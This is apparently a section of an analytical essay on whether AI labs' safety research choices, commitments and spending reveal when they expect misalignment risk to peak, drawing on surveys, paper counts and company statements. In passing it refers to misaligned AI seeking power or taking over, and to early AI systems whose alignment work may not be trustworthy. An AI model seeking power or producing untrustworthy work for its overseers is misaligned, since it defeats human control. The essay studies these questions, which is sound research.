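Tractability explains MIRI's history better than a belief about when risk will peak, because MIRI changed its methods while its view of the danger stayed the same.

It also explains DeepMind's preference for measures that fit its current training. Shah and colleagues wanted methods that would be ready in time, but they also gave priority to those that already had empirical support or seemed necessary for reducing risk. Someone who expects risk to peak with superintelligence could choose methods for the same reasons.

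However, judgements of tractability are partly beliefs about AI. Leike and MIRI's researchers judged the automation of alignment research so differently because they disagreed about whether an early system could be safe and capable enough to help, and whether people could trust its work. Estimating when risk will peak requires answering similar questions, so judgements of tractability are hard to separate completely from judgements about the timing of the peak.

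Some choices reflect an organization's skills rather than when it expects risk to peak. Of the 80 papers Delaney and colleagues found, 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, and Anthropic had produced more of these than OpenAI and DeepMind combined. Interpretability is useful against both early and late danger, so Anthropic's lead is better explained by the fact that some of its researchers had worked on the subject before they joined. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that Anthropic's focus on interpretability may have more to do with its values and history than with ordinary corporate incentives.

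Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research on frontier models needs an institution that can both work with large models and prioritize safety, which is how it saw itself. An organization's description of what the world needs is weaker evidence of its beliefs when it matches what the organization already does, though the argument may still be right. MIRI is the exception, since it gave up the work it knew best.

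### Money and competition

Safety research can also make AI more profitable, and RLHF is the standard example. In 2023, Anthropic said that RLHF was safety research but acknowledged that people in the field often debate this because RLHF also creates economic value.

Delaney and colleagues considered how each kind of research might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The table shows their five largest categories and honest AI, which tied for fifth.

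| Research | Papers | Main benefit or cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | Makes products much more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Helps with hiring, and may indirectly lead to better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Lets customers use AI where failures would be expensive |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators and to show that products are safe |
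| Power-seeking | 3 | Has little effect on reputation now, and some remedies could make AI less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Supports uses that require honesty, such as medical advice |

The companies published 31 papers on human feedback and three on power-seeking. Commercial value explains this gap better than beliefs about when risk will peak, because anyone who fears a misaligned AI taking over, whether early or late, has a reason to study power-seeking directly. But the gap may exaggerate how little the companies worked on power-seeking, because Delaney and colleagues put each paper in only one category, and most alignment research is also relevant to power-seeking.

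The category for human feedback also mixes different kinds of work. It includes ordinary RLHF, but Delaney and colleagues also use it to discuss OpenAI's experiment with weak supervisors, which was about supervising superhuman models. The paper counts therefore don't show how much effort went to early or late danger. They also don't measure staff or computing power, and they leave out unpublished research.

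Competition explains why companies with different strategies have changed in the same direction. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. A company that expected an early peak in risk would have had reason to strengthen its commitments as transformative AI approached. Pressure from rivals affects every company, whatever it believes about when risk will peak, and Anthropic cited that pressure as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

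DeepMind made one of its rules stricter in 2025, when it extended its safety-case requirement to internal use. Revenue also doesn't explain well why Anthropic decided to delay its next model by about six weeks, unless the company thought a better reputation was worth more than the lost sales, which is possible for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Internal power and intended readers

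A belief that risk would peak early is a poor explanation for OpenAI's refusal to give the Superalignment team more chips, because in 2025 the company was still looking for ways to align models more intelligent than people. Sutskever's loss of influence is a better explanation if most of Kahn's sources are right about when the shortage worsened. If the team was short of chips from the start, demand for chips elsewhere in the company is a more likely explanation.

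A company's spending may not reflect its researchers' fears. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a startup founder said that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, while their companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. He was explaining why companies would sell their best models instead of keeping them for internal use. The same pressure could lead a company to spend little on the risks of superintelligence even if most of its researchers feared it.

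Some documents from the same organization differ because they were written for different readers. Anthropic gave no probabilities for its three scenarios in its 2023 essay for the public. Olah told safety researchers on LessWrong how employees viewed the odds and how the research leaned toward the optimistic scenarios.

The purpose of DeepMind's plan also explains its narrow scope better than a belief that superintelligence is less dangerous would. Shah and colleagues described what a frontier developer should make its main approach to safety. They recommended slower research alongside it, including formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system will behave.

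### Do beliefs follow the work?

An organization's strategy can shape its beliefs, as well as the other way around. An organization may hire people who already share its outlook, and its staff may come to think that the danger lies where their own work would help. In 2023, Anthropic admitted to a similar possible bias, saying that its work on AI development might have influenced its expectation of rapid AI progress.

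The best evidence comes from interviews that Field and colleagues conducted with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits or elsewhere in the industry. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But most of those at frontier companies saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants also tended to report that their colleagues agreed with them.

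Participants suggested several reasons for this. Some at frontier companies said "deep believers" often leave academia to join these companies, which would mean that people choose employers who share their views. Employers may also influence what people are willing to say. A researcher at one company said managers encouraged discussion of AI that improves itself, while academics feared for their funding or reputation if they raised the subject. Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

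Company researchers may also know more. One former employee said that people inside the companies had seen how quickly AI improved and how earlier arguments against rapid progress had failed. If so, their work changed their beliefs by giving them better evidence.

The interviews are weak evidence about the four organizations. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, and they were not a random sample. To protect participants' anonymity, Field and colleagues did not publish which company each person worked for. They asked about AI research that accelerates itself, not about when misalignment risk would peak. Eighteen participants worried that such research would make other dangers worse, but that could happen at the early stage, the late stage or both.

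Larger surveys don't show that working in industry generally makes people expect extreme outcomes. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, and the proportion was similar in academia and industry. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk in a 2022 survey. But "industry" covers many employers besides the few frontier companies, and worrying about existential risk is different from expecting AI to automate research.

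Researchers don't divide neatly by employer either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities.

Several surveys come close to asking when risk will peak. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), a MIRI employee asked roughly 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that AI systems not doing what people intended would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. Forty-four replied, and their median answer was about 30%. When asked for their employer, only 27 named one, of whom five worked at MIRI and none at DeepMind. The survey did not ask which systems the risk would come from.

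Soon afterwards, 75 researchers responded to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else. One scenario, "Superintelligence", involved a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity. On average they thought the scenarios about equally likely, but individuals had strong and conflicting opinions. If colleagues at one organization disagree this much, few of them may hold the belief that its strategy seems to reveal.

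*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) groups its 111 respondents by role (safety researchers, academics or industry professionals) rather than by organization. No one seems to have surveyed researchers at these four organizations about when they expect misalignment risk to peak.

To separate the effects of hiring and persuasion, a survey would have to ask people when they expect misalignment risk to peak, both when they join an organization and a few years later. Suppose that 40% of AI researchers expect a late peak, compared with 70% of an organization's new recruits and 75% of the same recruits three years later. Of the 35-point difference between the experienced staff and the field, 30 points would have existed before they started work. The survey should follow the same people, including those who leave.

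Reverse causation matters less for learning what an organization believes than for judging whether the belief is correct. If Anthropic's researchers came to fear a particular danger because they study it, they still fear it, and their spending may still reflect that. But if organizations mostly recruit people who agree with them, a thousand employees who share a belief are much weaker evidence for it than a thousand people who reached it independently.

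### The case for inferring beliefs from strategies

The best argument for inferring beliefs from strategies is that choices that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than statements. Suppose 95% of companies that fear a catastrophe would say so, and 80% of companies that don't fear one would also say so, to protect their reputations. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a company fears a catastrophe should be only about 54% confident after hearing it say so. If 40% of companies that fear a catastrophe would delay a model for six weeks, but only 10% of the others would, a delay should raise that person's confidence from 50% to 80%.

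Such a delay is good evidence that a company is afraid, but it doesn't show which systems the company fears. MIRI's decision to give up two decades of work doesn't show this by itself either, but MIRI's account of the danger makes it fairly clear which systems it fears.

There is also some evidence that beliefs about AI's future affect people's priorities. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which 59 leaders answered in February 2026, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward putting in fewer. However, the respondents were only stating preferences, and expecting AGI by a certain date is different from expecting risk to peak then.

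Commenters criticized the survey because its respondents came from a group the organizers had selected for similar outlooks. One also found the question about resources ambiguous, since some respondents may have wanted more money for everything while others assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one cause meant less for another.

The organizations' strategies match their views on whether AI progress will be continuous more closely. MIRI expects a sharp break between weaker and stronger systems and wants to stop before it, while the companies expect gradual progress and keep building. This gives some support to inferring from their strategies when they expect risk to peak, because a sharp break would be a reason to expect much of the danger late. Gradual progress, though, is compatible with either an early or a late peak.

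The pattern is hard to interpret with only four organizations, since the three that rely on gradual progress are also the three that sell AI. But Christiano argued for something like the companies' approach in 2022 while running a research organization with no AI products to sell, so a belief in gradual progress can lead to that approach without a commercial motive.
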